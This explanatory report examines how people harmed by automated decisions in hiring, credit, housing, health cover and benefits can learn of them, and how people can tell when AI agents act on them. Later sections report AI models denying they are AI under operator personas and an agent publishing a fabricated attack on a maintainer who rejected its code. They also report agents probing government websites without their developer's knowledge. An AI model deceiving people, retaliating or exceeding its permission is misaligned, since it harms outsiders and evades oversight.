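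To find a difference like that, someone needs the outcomes and ages of thousands of applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Judge Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. It is unclear why this has not happened, though the plaintiffs' preparation may be part of the reason. In January 2026 she said their lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, while the lawyers complained that Workday's documents were late or incomplete. Workday has also tested its software for bias, but by June a judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, so the plaintiffs cannot see them.

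A hearing on both of Workday's requests is set for 9 March 2027. If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims one by one. Each would then need evidence that the software had screened them, and Workday says that evidence is missing.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: a right to see the score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. They claim that the scores Eightfold gives job applicants are consumer reports, like those from a credit bureau or a background-check company, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 therefore entitles applicants to know about them. They do not have to prove that Eightfold's software discriminates.

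The act covers more than debts. A consumer report can be any communication from a reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics" that an employer will use in deciding whether to hire. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice list what follows if a score counts as one:

1. Before getting the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and obtain the applicant's permission.
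2. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must supply a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights.
3. The agency must show people the information it holds on them when they ask, and investigate what they say is wrong.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a link that included "eightfold.ai/careers". She received no interview, no separate notice and no report. The link gave her the vendor's name, which is more than most rejected applicants have, but she could not tell from it whether Eightfold had scored her, what the score was or where the data came from. Her lawyers therefore make their allegations on these points "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet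 prove.

Eightfold replies that it only supplies software, which employers use internally. That matters because the act regulates businesses that assemble or evaluate information about people to furnish reports to third parties. An employer that reads its own applicants' CVs is not such a business, and a company that sells it a tool for sorting them might not be either. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Eightfold brings in information of its own. They allege that it adds data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, draws inferences about people's attitudes and intelligence, and keeps applicants' data to evaluate them and others for later jobs. If so, Eightfold looks much more like a background-check company than it would if its software scored only what the applicant and the employer put in.

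Seeing the report would help most with factual errors. The bookkeeper whose CV seemed to have a four-year gap could point out the mistake before being rejected. A prediction that someone is a poor match for a job is harder to dispute, because the applicant can't show that it is false. Another difficulty is that an employer might say it had rejected nobody because of a score and had simply stopped reading at number 40. The plaintiffs try to prevent this by treating a low ranking as an unfavourable action in itself, which could mean sending copies of the report to thousands of applicants for a single job.

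### Who can find out, and when

In both cases, the missing information already existed when the applicant was rejected. The label or score is made for recruiters, so the employer can see it at once. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have switched on AI features, and that it can look up the label an applicant received if the customer consents. Without that consent, its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it.

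Under the court's plan in *Mobley*, applicants learn of the screening in stages, years later. Someone rejected in the autumn of 2020 could have found out in 2026 that at least one employer on their list had used the AI features, but may never find out whether those features assessed their own application. Learning even this much required a first plaintiff who sued on a suspicion, a judge who found the suspicion plausible, and an advertisement that the applicant happened to see. The form was no use to applicants under 40, who could not join the age collective.

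If Kistler and Bhaumik win, employers would routinely have to tell applicants about the scoring beforehand and let them see the result before rejecting them, even if the applicants had suspected nothing. New York City's hiring law and some state laws already require notices about automated tools. But the right would cover only software that a court regards as producing consumer reports. An employer that built its own screening model and gave it only the applications it received would probably not have to give applicants a report or change its rejection e-mails.

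## What does a person refused credit, housing, health cover or benefits learn about the model?

US lenders have had to explain their refusals for almost fifty years, so a refused borrower usually learns more than a rejected job applicant. But the explanation covers the borrower's circumstances and doesn't have to mention that a model made the decision. Tenants, patients and people claiming benefits have different rights, and some learned how software had assessed them only after lawyers or journalists investigated.

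### What a lender has to tell the applicant

The U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code) gives a lender thirty days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Since a 1976 amendment, applicants have also had a right to the "specific reasons", in a statement called an adverse action notice, if the lender refuses or offers substantially worse terms than they asked for. The lender can send the reasons with its decision or just tell the applicant that they have sixty days to request them. An applicant who has to request the reasons and doesn't do so learns little more than a rejected job applicant does.

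The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the act. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

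Under Regulation B, a lender also can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. This rule gets applicants more useful information, but it can hide the use of a scoring system, which a letter about a failed score would reveal. The reasons given instead, such as "length of residence", could equally have come from a loan officer reading the file.

Many lenders combine a model with human review. If the applicant fails the model's test, the lender's stated reasons for refusal must come from the factors the model scored. If the applicant passes but a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender therefore has to know which stage produced the refusal, but it doesn't have to tell the applicant.

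The second law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Kistler and Bhaumik are trying to apply to job applicants' scores. It covers anyone who makes an unfavorable decision based partly on a consumer report, including landlords and insurers. They must disclose any credit score they used, name the agency that supplied the report, and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report within sixty days and dispute errors. A credit score suggests that statistics played a part, but it doesn't show whether a model made the decision, because a loan officer may use credit scores too. Neither law requires the notice to name the developer of the lender's own model.

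### How a score becomes two or three reasons

Suppose a lender rents a scoring model that awards points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant gets 165. The lender can choose the reasons for the notice by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The CFPB's commentary also allows the lender to use the average for all applicants. The invented figures below show both methods.

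| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 62 | +8 | 75 | −5 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 42 | −22 | 46 | −26 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 30 | −18 | 31 | −19 |
| Debt compared with income | 38 | 45 | −7 | 60 | −22 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 23 | +2 | 26 | −1 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | −37 | 238 | −73 |

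With the first method, the three largest shortfalls are length of credit history, time in current job and debt compared with income, so the lender lists those in the notice. The applicant can infer that each counted against the application, and that payment history probably mattered less. But the applicant can't work out the pass mark, how close the application came to it, how much each factor counted or what facts the lender had on record.

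Suppose one of those facts is wrong. The applicant has worked in the same office for nine years, but the employer merged with another company four months ago and the payroll record now shows the new company's name, so the model scores the applicant as someone who has just changed jobs. Nine years would have earned 48 points instead of 12, bringing the total to 201, enough for approval.

"Time in current job" might make the applicant suspicious, but it might also suggest that the lender likes to see ten years, since the notice doesn't mention four months. The applicant might not see this clue at all, depending on the lender's method. Regulation B doesn't fix the number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender gives only two, the first method produces credit history and time in job, while the second produces credit history and debt. An applicant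 who gets the second letter has no reason to think about job dates and will probably try to pay off some debt.

### The same mistake, with different rights

If the lender got the payroll record from a consumer reporting agency, the notice must name the agency. The applicant can then order a free copy of the report, find the wrong date and dispute it.

If the record came from another outside company that isn't a reporting agency, the applicant gets less help. The lender must mention the right to ask for an explanation, but the applicant has to ask in writing within sixty days, and the lender then has to disclose only the "nature of the information". "Employment records" might be a sufficient answer. If the lender took the date from a payslip the applicant uploaded, neither of these rights applies.

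These differences matter more as lenders look beyond traditional credit files. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that when a lender refuses a borrower based on rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history. It also reports the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

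A notice can also lead the applicant to check the wrong record. The lender in the example probably took the credit history from a credit bureau, so the notice would name the bureau. The applicant might order the bureau's report, find no mistakes and decide that the refusal was fair. The payroll record would still show four months when the applicant tried another lender.

### What US law still requires

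The CFPB once told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they had to give specific reasons for refusing someone credit even if their algorithm was too complex for them to identify those reasons.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that ticking the closest reason on the agency's sample form is not enough if that reason is vague or inaccurate. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender might have to identify the type of shop.

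The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, including one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

The duty to give specific reasons survives, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The CFPB states in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* that circulars do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a nonprofit that supports lawyers for consumers, notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the documents' conclusions. NCLC (2025) also advises lawyers on how to keep using the documents in court. Still, a lender that sends vague reasons now has less cause to expect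 the CFPB to act against it, and refused applicants may have to enforce the rule themselves.

The CFPB made a bigger change in April 2026, when it rewrote other parts of Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the regulation had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977. These claims let borrowers challenge a lending practice without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could meet equally well.

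Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Borrowers who sue under the act must show intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. The CFPB argues that the act's text never supported allowing disparate-impact claims. NCLC replies that courts, regulators and Congress had accepted them for decades. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court. The Alliance's co-plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under state laws and, for housing, the Fair Housing Act.

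The new rule leaves adverse action notices unchanged but makes them less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Suppose a notice gives "college attended" as a reason. Before July, a borrower could have used that to start building a claim that the factor disadvantaged Black applicants, whatever the lender intended. Under the new rule, the borrower also needs evidence of the lender's intentions, which a list of factors can't provide.

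### Explaining a refusal and overturning it

Even a much fuller explanation might not help the applicant with the wrong job date. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision. A refused person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and tries to find out what to change before applying again, while one who contests the decision tries to show that it was wrong. Most technical work on explaining models has concentrated on recourse.

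The paper examines three common kinds of explanation. A counterfactual describes a similar applicant who would have received the opposite decision. A method called LIME estimates whether each factor helps or hurts applicants similar to the person being assessed. An anchor is a small set of facts that almost always produces the same decision, even when other details change.

An explanation may show that the model does something odd, such as favouring people who ask for larger loans. The paper proves that a conflict with the applicant's common sense, even if that common sense is right, shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among similar cases. The refusal could still be correct. Since most models make some mistakes, the lender can admit the oddity and stand by its decision.

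In the worked example, the lender might send a counterfactual that reads, "We would have approved you if your debts had been much lower." This is useful for a future application, but it doesn't correct the job date. If the lender had written, "We would have approved you if you had been in your job for nine years," the applicant would have spotted the mistake immediately. So an explanation can lead to a successful challenge, but here only if the lender happens to pick the factor with the error.

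To overturn the refusal, the applicant needs to know that the lender recorded four months, and needs a letter from the employer confirming nine years. Someone must then rerun the model with the correct figure. The new total, 201, is above the lender's pass mark, so the lender can't reject it without doubting the model it relies on. The paper recommends letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs. It acknowledges that this could expose a company's proprietary information, though a lender could reduce that risk by rerunning the model on the applicant's behalf.

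Another kind of evidence is disagreement between models. Arbitrary choices during training, such as the random numbers a developer starts with, can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve. Whichever decision the recorded facts justify, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

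That seems a better argument for human review than for automatic approval, because the 65 models that refuse could be right. The calculation also depends on the recorded facts being correct. If "four months" is wrong and all 100 models receive it, they might all refuse, and their agreement would make a mistaken decision look very reliable.

The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. For example, an applicant might have enough savings to repay the whole loan, but the model doesn't take savings as an input. A decision-maker who uses this extra information well should, in theory, make no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. However, the lender has no formula for weighing savings, so the applicant has to persuade a person. The paper argues that European data-protection law already gives people rights to much of this evidence. A US adverse action notice provides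 very little of it, since it lists factors but not the values recorded for them, and doesn't have to offer a rerun or a review.

### What people knew in four disputes

Earnest, a US student-loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had a rule automatically refusing applicants without a green card, and that it sent some refusal notices without accurate, specific reasons. The settlement did not establish whether these allegations were true.

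Even with a perfect notice, a refused graduate would have learned only that their college was a factor in the decision. But the attorney general could demand the records needed to look for a racial pattern. The paper's three kinds of evidence wouldn't help much either, because a college's default rate could be accurate and useful for predicting repayment while its use still caused the harm the attorney general alleged.

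Mary Louis learned much sooner that software was involved. In 2021 she applied to rent an apartment in Massachusetts, and the management company emailed her that a third-party screening service had refused her tenancy. The service, SafeRent, scores applicants for landlords. Louis had a housing voucher that would pay part of the rent, and landlord references showing many years of on-time payments. When she sent the references, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

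Louis knew about the software and had evidence that might have changed the decision, but nobody would consider it. Because she was applying to rent, not to borrow, she also had no right to the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. Louis and other tenants sued, alleging that the score relied too heavily on credit history, ignored the value of vouchers and discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and accepted five years of limits on scoring applicants with vouchers.

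In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the families of two dead patients accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut off payment for nursing care too early. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older Americans. The families allege that nH Predict estimated how long each patient would need care, and that the insurer stopped paying on that basis even when doctors disagreed. They also allege that staff refused to show patients the algorithm's reports, calling them proprietary. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue.

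Patients knew when their cover would end and could appeal without knowing about nH Predict, since a doctor's notes might be enough to win. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals untested. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested refusals were correct, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong. The reversal rate therefore can't show how often the insurer was wrong, especially as people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

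The 0.2% figure may also be too low for these patients. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people in Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. KFF's figures cover many insurers and kinds of treatment, so they neither confirm nor disprove the allegation about nH Predict.

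In Michigan, some people did not even know they had been accused of benefit fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraudulent claims. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period, so someone who had worked for one month and then lost the job appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to answer. If they did not reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case.

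The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. When it later reviewed more than 22,000 fully automated fraud findings, it reversed 93% of them. Unlike the success rate of appeals, this figure did not depend on who had complained. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

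That lawsuit nearly failed because of a six-month deadline for claims against the state. Michigan argued that the six months began when the agency issued its fraud notices, which would have excluded people who sued only after losing money. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

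## Can people tell when an AI agent has contacted them or acted on them?

People usually can't tell from a message or voice that it comes from an AI agent, and if they ask, the AI may not answer truthfully. An agent can also reach people who never applied for anything, on behalf of someone they have never heard of, whereas job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants at least know which organisation they approached.

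### How agents reach outsiders

A background agent carries out tasks with little supervision for its operator, the person or business that set it running. Suppose a roofing company connects one to its e-mail account and calendar and tells it to find work. The agent searches property listings for older houses, writes to 400 homeowners and signs each message "Claire". When a homeowner replies, the agent answers and books a visit. Nobody at the company has to read the messages. If the agent invents a discount or claims that a sound roof is about to leak, the e-mail looks to the homeowner as if a pushy roofer wrote it.

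An AI agent could haggle over a used car, book tables at five restaurants and cancel four, post in a forum, submit code to a software project, or file a complaint against a hotel on a guest's behalf. The hotel manager may spend an hour answering the complaint without knowing whether the guest has read it.

Software for this kind of work is widely available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Developers advertised 11 of them for business work such as sales, support and recruitment, and 7 for tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. Some of the business agents start work whenever an e-mail arrives or a database changes, without anyone prompting them.

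Someone who uses a chatbot can usually flag a bad answer in the same window. A homeowner contacted by a roofer's AI agent has no account with the agent's developer and no button for reporting a problem. The homeowner can complain only to the roofer, who may be happy with the bookings. There is also no obvious place to send such cases. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting them.

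### Recognising the text or the voice

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews existing research and concludes that people can no longer reliably identify AI-written text, even when they know they might be shown some. In one study it cites, experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by humans. In another, language models passed a Turing test, in which a judge tries to work out from a typed conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine.

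The evidence on voices is less direct. Gausen and colleagues report that synthetic speech has improved so much that the usual listening tests barely distinguish good systems from better ones. Those tests measure how good a voice sounds, not whether a listener would mistake it for a person on the telephone. Still, a robotic tone is no longer a reliable sign that a caller is a machine.

Participants in recognition studies have an advantage over someone reading everyday e-mail, because researchers have asked them to look for a machine. A reader who does become suspicious will also mistake many people's messages for a machine's. Suppose agents wrote 10 of the 100 e-mails in an inbox, and the reader classifies 60% of each kind correctly. The reader will then suspect 6 of the agents' e-mails and 36 of the 90 that people wrote, so six out of seven suspicions will be wrong. These figures are invented,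 but the problem arises whenever people still write most of the messages.

### Four months on r/changemyview

University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI-generated comments could change the minds of people who had no reason to expect them. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how the researchers posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Their invented identities included a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, a trauma counselor and a sexual assault survivor.

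The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its volunteer moderators look for rule-breaking, but they learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended.

The consequences came within days of the moderators telling the forum's members about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned it, and the company said it was making formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the university as saying that the researchers had decided not to publish their results. The comments drew these responses only once people knew that an AI had written them and which university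 was responsible.

The experiment was not designed to measure whether readers could tell that an AI wrote the comments. Some readers may have suspected a bot and scrolled on. The researchers also reviewed each comment before posting it, which could have removed the oddest ones, so people might recognise an unsupervised agent more often. But university researchers had a reason to disclose the experiment that most operators lack. A company that posted the same comments to promote a product would not have written to the moderators afterwards.

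### What agents disclose by default

Operators and developers could tell outsiders when an AI is contacting them or acting on them, and some laws require disclosure for certain calls and chats. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents they reviewed. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may in practice disclose that they are AI. They also left out agents built for a single trade, which would exclude a product that only makes sales calls.

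Developers of business agents generally leave disclosure to the businesses that buy them. In the roofing example, the software company would expect the roofer to tell homeowners that "Claire" is an AI. The roofer may not know of any duty to do so, and may expect fewer homeowners to reply if they are told.

Agents that browse the web leave traces, but these are mostly visible to whoever runs the website. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that attached a digital signature to each request, which a site can check against a published key. Six others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors from agents. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that this makes it harder for retailers to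 detect fraud and work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Even a signed request may not help a hotel receptionist, who sees a name and a date on the booking screen.

Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act on websites for its user, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". It uses this comparison to justify ignoring the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. The comparison partly holds, since a restaurant doesn't ask whether a secretary made the booking. But if a secretary keeps cancelling, the restaurant can ask whom they work for, and one secretary can't make a thousand bookings in an afternoon. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

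### Asking the AI

A suspicious person can ask, "Are you an AI?" Gausen and colleagues tested how six models would answer. They wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of background instructions, like those an operator gives a model before it talks to anyone. They ran every combination ten times, which produced 7,000 answers for each model. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it said plainly that the speaker was an AI, so a reply like "That's kinda deep for me" did not count.

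With instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AI. An instruction to be Jane, a 20-year-old woman, could bring disclosure below 50% in most of them, even though it didn't tell them to hide that they were AI. When the instructions also told the model never to say it was an AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of its typed answers. Disclosure stayed below 25% even when "Always disclose you are AI when asked" was added to those instructions.

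The researchers also tested two of the models by voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the other, made by Hume, showed no consistent pattern. Results from typed chats may therefore not hold for phone calls. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better. Each test was a single question in English, so models may also do worse in a long conversation.

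People sometimes ask less directly, such as by asking a financial adviser where they trained. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) put questions like this to 16 models with downloadable weights. Each model received either neutral instructions or a professional identity, then answered four questions about how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned and where its limits lay. Another AI model classified the 19,200 answers, counting an answer as disclosure if it acknowledged, even indirectly, that an AI was speaking.

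| Identity in the instructions | Answers that disclosed an AI |
|---|---|
| None, or "AI assistant" | 99.8–99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some of the models given the neurosurgeon identity described a medical school and a surgical residency. When first asked where their knowledge came from, models with this identity disclosed that they were AI in only 3.8% of answers. This implies a rate of about 31% across the other three questions. Someone who keeps asking may learn more, though the higher rate could also reflect the different questions. The wording of each identity could matter as much as the profession. The neurosurgeon's instructions mentioned 25 years of experience and leading hospitals, while the adviser's mentioned only having helped hundreds of clients.

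Diep then tried to raise disclosure while keeping the neurosurgeon identity. Telling the models to prioritise honesty raised the rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%, whereas a single sentence telling them to answer honestly if asked about their "true nature" raised it to 66.6%. The models could therefore disclose while playing the role, but an operator who wants outsiders to believe "Claire" is a real person will leave that sentence out.

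Asking callers whether they are an AI can also mislead people if models often fail to disclose it. Suppose a caller is equally likely to be a person or an AI, and that all people, and all AIs that don't disclose, say they are human. If every AI disclosed, every caller who claimed to be human would be. If half did, one in three callers who claimed to be human would be an AI. If only 1.5% did, almost half would be, and the person asking would know hardly more than before.

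People also have to suspect that they are dealing with an AI before they will ask. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, but accept that this can't directly help people who never think to. They mention fraudsters who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A parent who hears their child crying on the phone is unlikely to ask whether the voice is an AI.

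### The matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, knew from the start that an AI was involved but could not find out whose it was. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun offered the project a code change. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands each new contribution. The agent behind the account then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. He described the attack the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

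The account did not hide very well that an AI agent was running it. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, a running joke among users of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software for running agents on a personal computer. Shambaugh knew about it and had experimented with coding agents. Recognising the agent let him rule out an obsessive human who might turn violent, and he spent hours that day drafting his side of the story. He doubts that most people would be so well prepared.

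Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so no company could switch the agent off. With a volunteer's help, he charted the account's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack 8 hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the activity record can't show what instructions the agent started with or who wrote them. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, while the agent went on offering code to other projects.

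The operator wrote to him in mid-February, anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises what they disclosed:

- The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it apart from the operator's personal data.
- The operator switched between models from several developers, so that no developer could see everything the agent did.
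- A personality file told the agent to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down". It contained no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.
- The operator had neither asked for the attack nor read it before it went online.

When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually told it, "you respond, dont ask me", according to the copy of the statement on Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned. Nobody can check this properly while the operator stays anonymous, and the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

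The operator apologised, and the account later became inactive on GitHub, the site where the agent had offered its code. Shambaugh's complaint reached someone who could stop the agent, but only because the story spread widely and the operator chose to answer. Shambaugh still doesn't know whom he would sue. The developers whose models the agent used each saw only part of its work, and they would need to know which model wrote the post to learn anything from the case.

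By Shambaugh's rough count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its attack on him and not to his own post. The agent's post openly complained about the treatment of AI agents, so these comments suggest that the harm didn't depend on readers mistaking its author for a human.

### When the developer doesn't know either

Even a large company may not notice what agents running on its own systems are doing. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company found this during a review of its models' misbehavior and said it was notifying organisations whose systems might be affected, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). The Irish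 Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. The agents reached only public information on the commission's sites, and OpenAI found no sign that they had changed anything there.

Outsiders found further incidents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, reconstructs agents' activity from public web archives. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently looking for school statistics. Transluce told the department on 25 September, a hundred days later.

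Researchers at Transluce had a good idea of what the agents were looking for, because the data matched a question in a published test for AI search tools. The tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Even with months of archived requests, these specialists couldn't name the developer with confidence, so a homeowner with one e-mail has little chance of doing so.

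### Harm that arrives through a person or a company

The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh and attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh guesses that the tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and produced plausible sentences instead. This time no agent had contacted him, and the false quotations reached the public through a reporter and an established publication.

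Shambaugh could spot the error because he knew what he had written, and he knew which publication to ask for a correction. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this accountability working, since more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement and knew whom to be annoyed with. The complaint changed how one publication dealt with one article, and it put pressure on the reporter and editors but not on whoever built the tool.

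Most people harmed in this way have fewer clues that an AI was involved. Of the 13 business agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 can update records in a company's customer database. Suppose an agent at an electricity supplier is clearing out duplicate accounts. It finds two customers called J. Morgan on the same street, treats them as one person and closes the older account. A month later, the customer who held that account loses a discount and receives a bill for the wrong house.

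When the customer telephones, a member of staff sees "Account closed: duplicate" on the record and naturally assumes that a colleague made a mistake. The staff member apologises and reopens the account, but the AI agent that closed it goes on merging the records of people who share a name and a street. The agent never wrote or spoke to the customer, so the customer had no chance to recognise it as an AI. Asking "Are you an AI?" on the phone would get a truthful "no", because the staff member is human and may not know about the agent either.

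To find the cause, someone at the supplier would have to be able to see that the agent had made the change. Even then, the supplier might not be able to tell why the agent made it. Staufer and colleagues describe such agents as a joint product of the software company and the business that sets them up, in this case the supplier. The supplier has no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the software company can't foresee every customer list that someone will use the agent on.

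## Does the silence of affected people let harmful AI behavior persist?

Silence probably lets some harmful AI behavior persist, but the best evidence comes from workplace safety. When a US immigration programme made Hispanic workers more reluctant to complain to safety inspectors, injuries at their workplaces rose. No published study seems to have made a similar comparison for AI systems, so the argument about AI depends more on what deployers gain and lose from harmful behavior and how much of it they can see.

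### When harm pays

Suppose a harmful behavior earns the deployer *b* each time it happens. With probability *q*, someone traces the harm to that behavior, and the deployer then loses *L*. The behavior is profitable, and so tends to spread, when *b* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *b* is $2 and *L* is $50, it is profitable when *q* is below 4%.

If fewer complainants identify the software as the cause, *q* can fall below that threshold even if people complain as much as before. Suppose 10% of the people harmed complain and 80% of those complainants identify the software. Then *q* is 8%, the expected loss is $4 per case, and the deployer does better without the behavior. If only 20% of the complainants identify the software, *q* falls to 2% and the expected loss to $1, so the deployer profits from the behavior.

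In the invented example of the screening tool that misread dates, *q* was even lower. Only 15 of every 10,000 wrongful rejections led to a complaint that reached the right office. The table below uses the generous assumption that each of those complaints costs the deployer the full *L*.

| Situation | *q* | Expected loss per case if *L* is $50 | *L* needed to outweigh a $2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
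| No notice about the software | 0.15% | $0.08 | $1,333 |
| Perfect notice | 0.75% | $0.38 | $267 |
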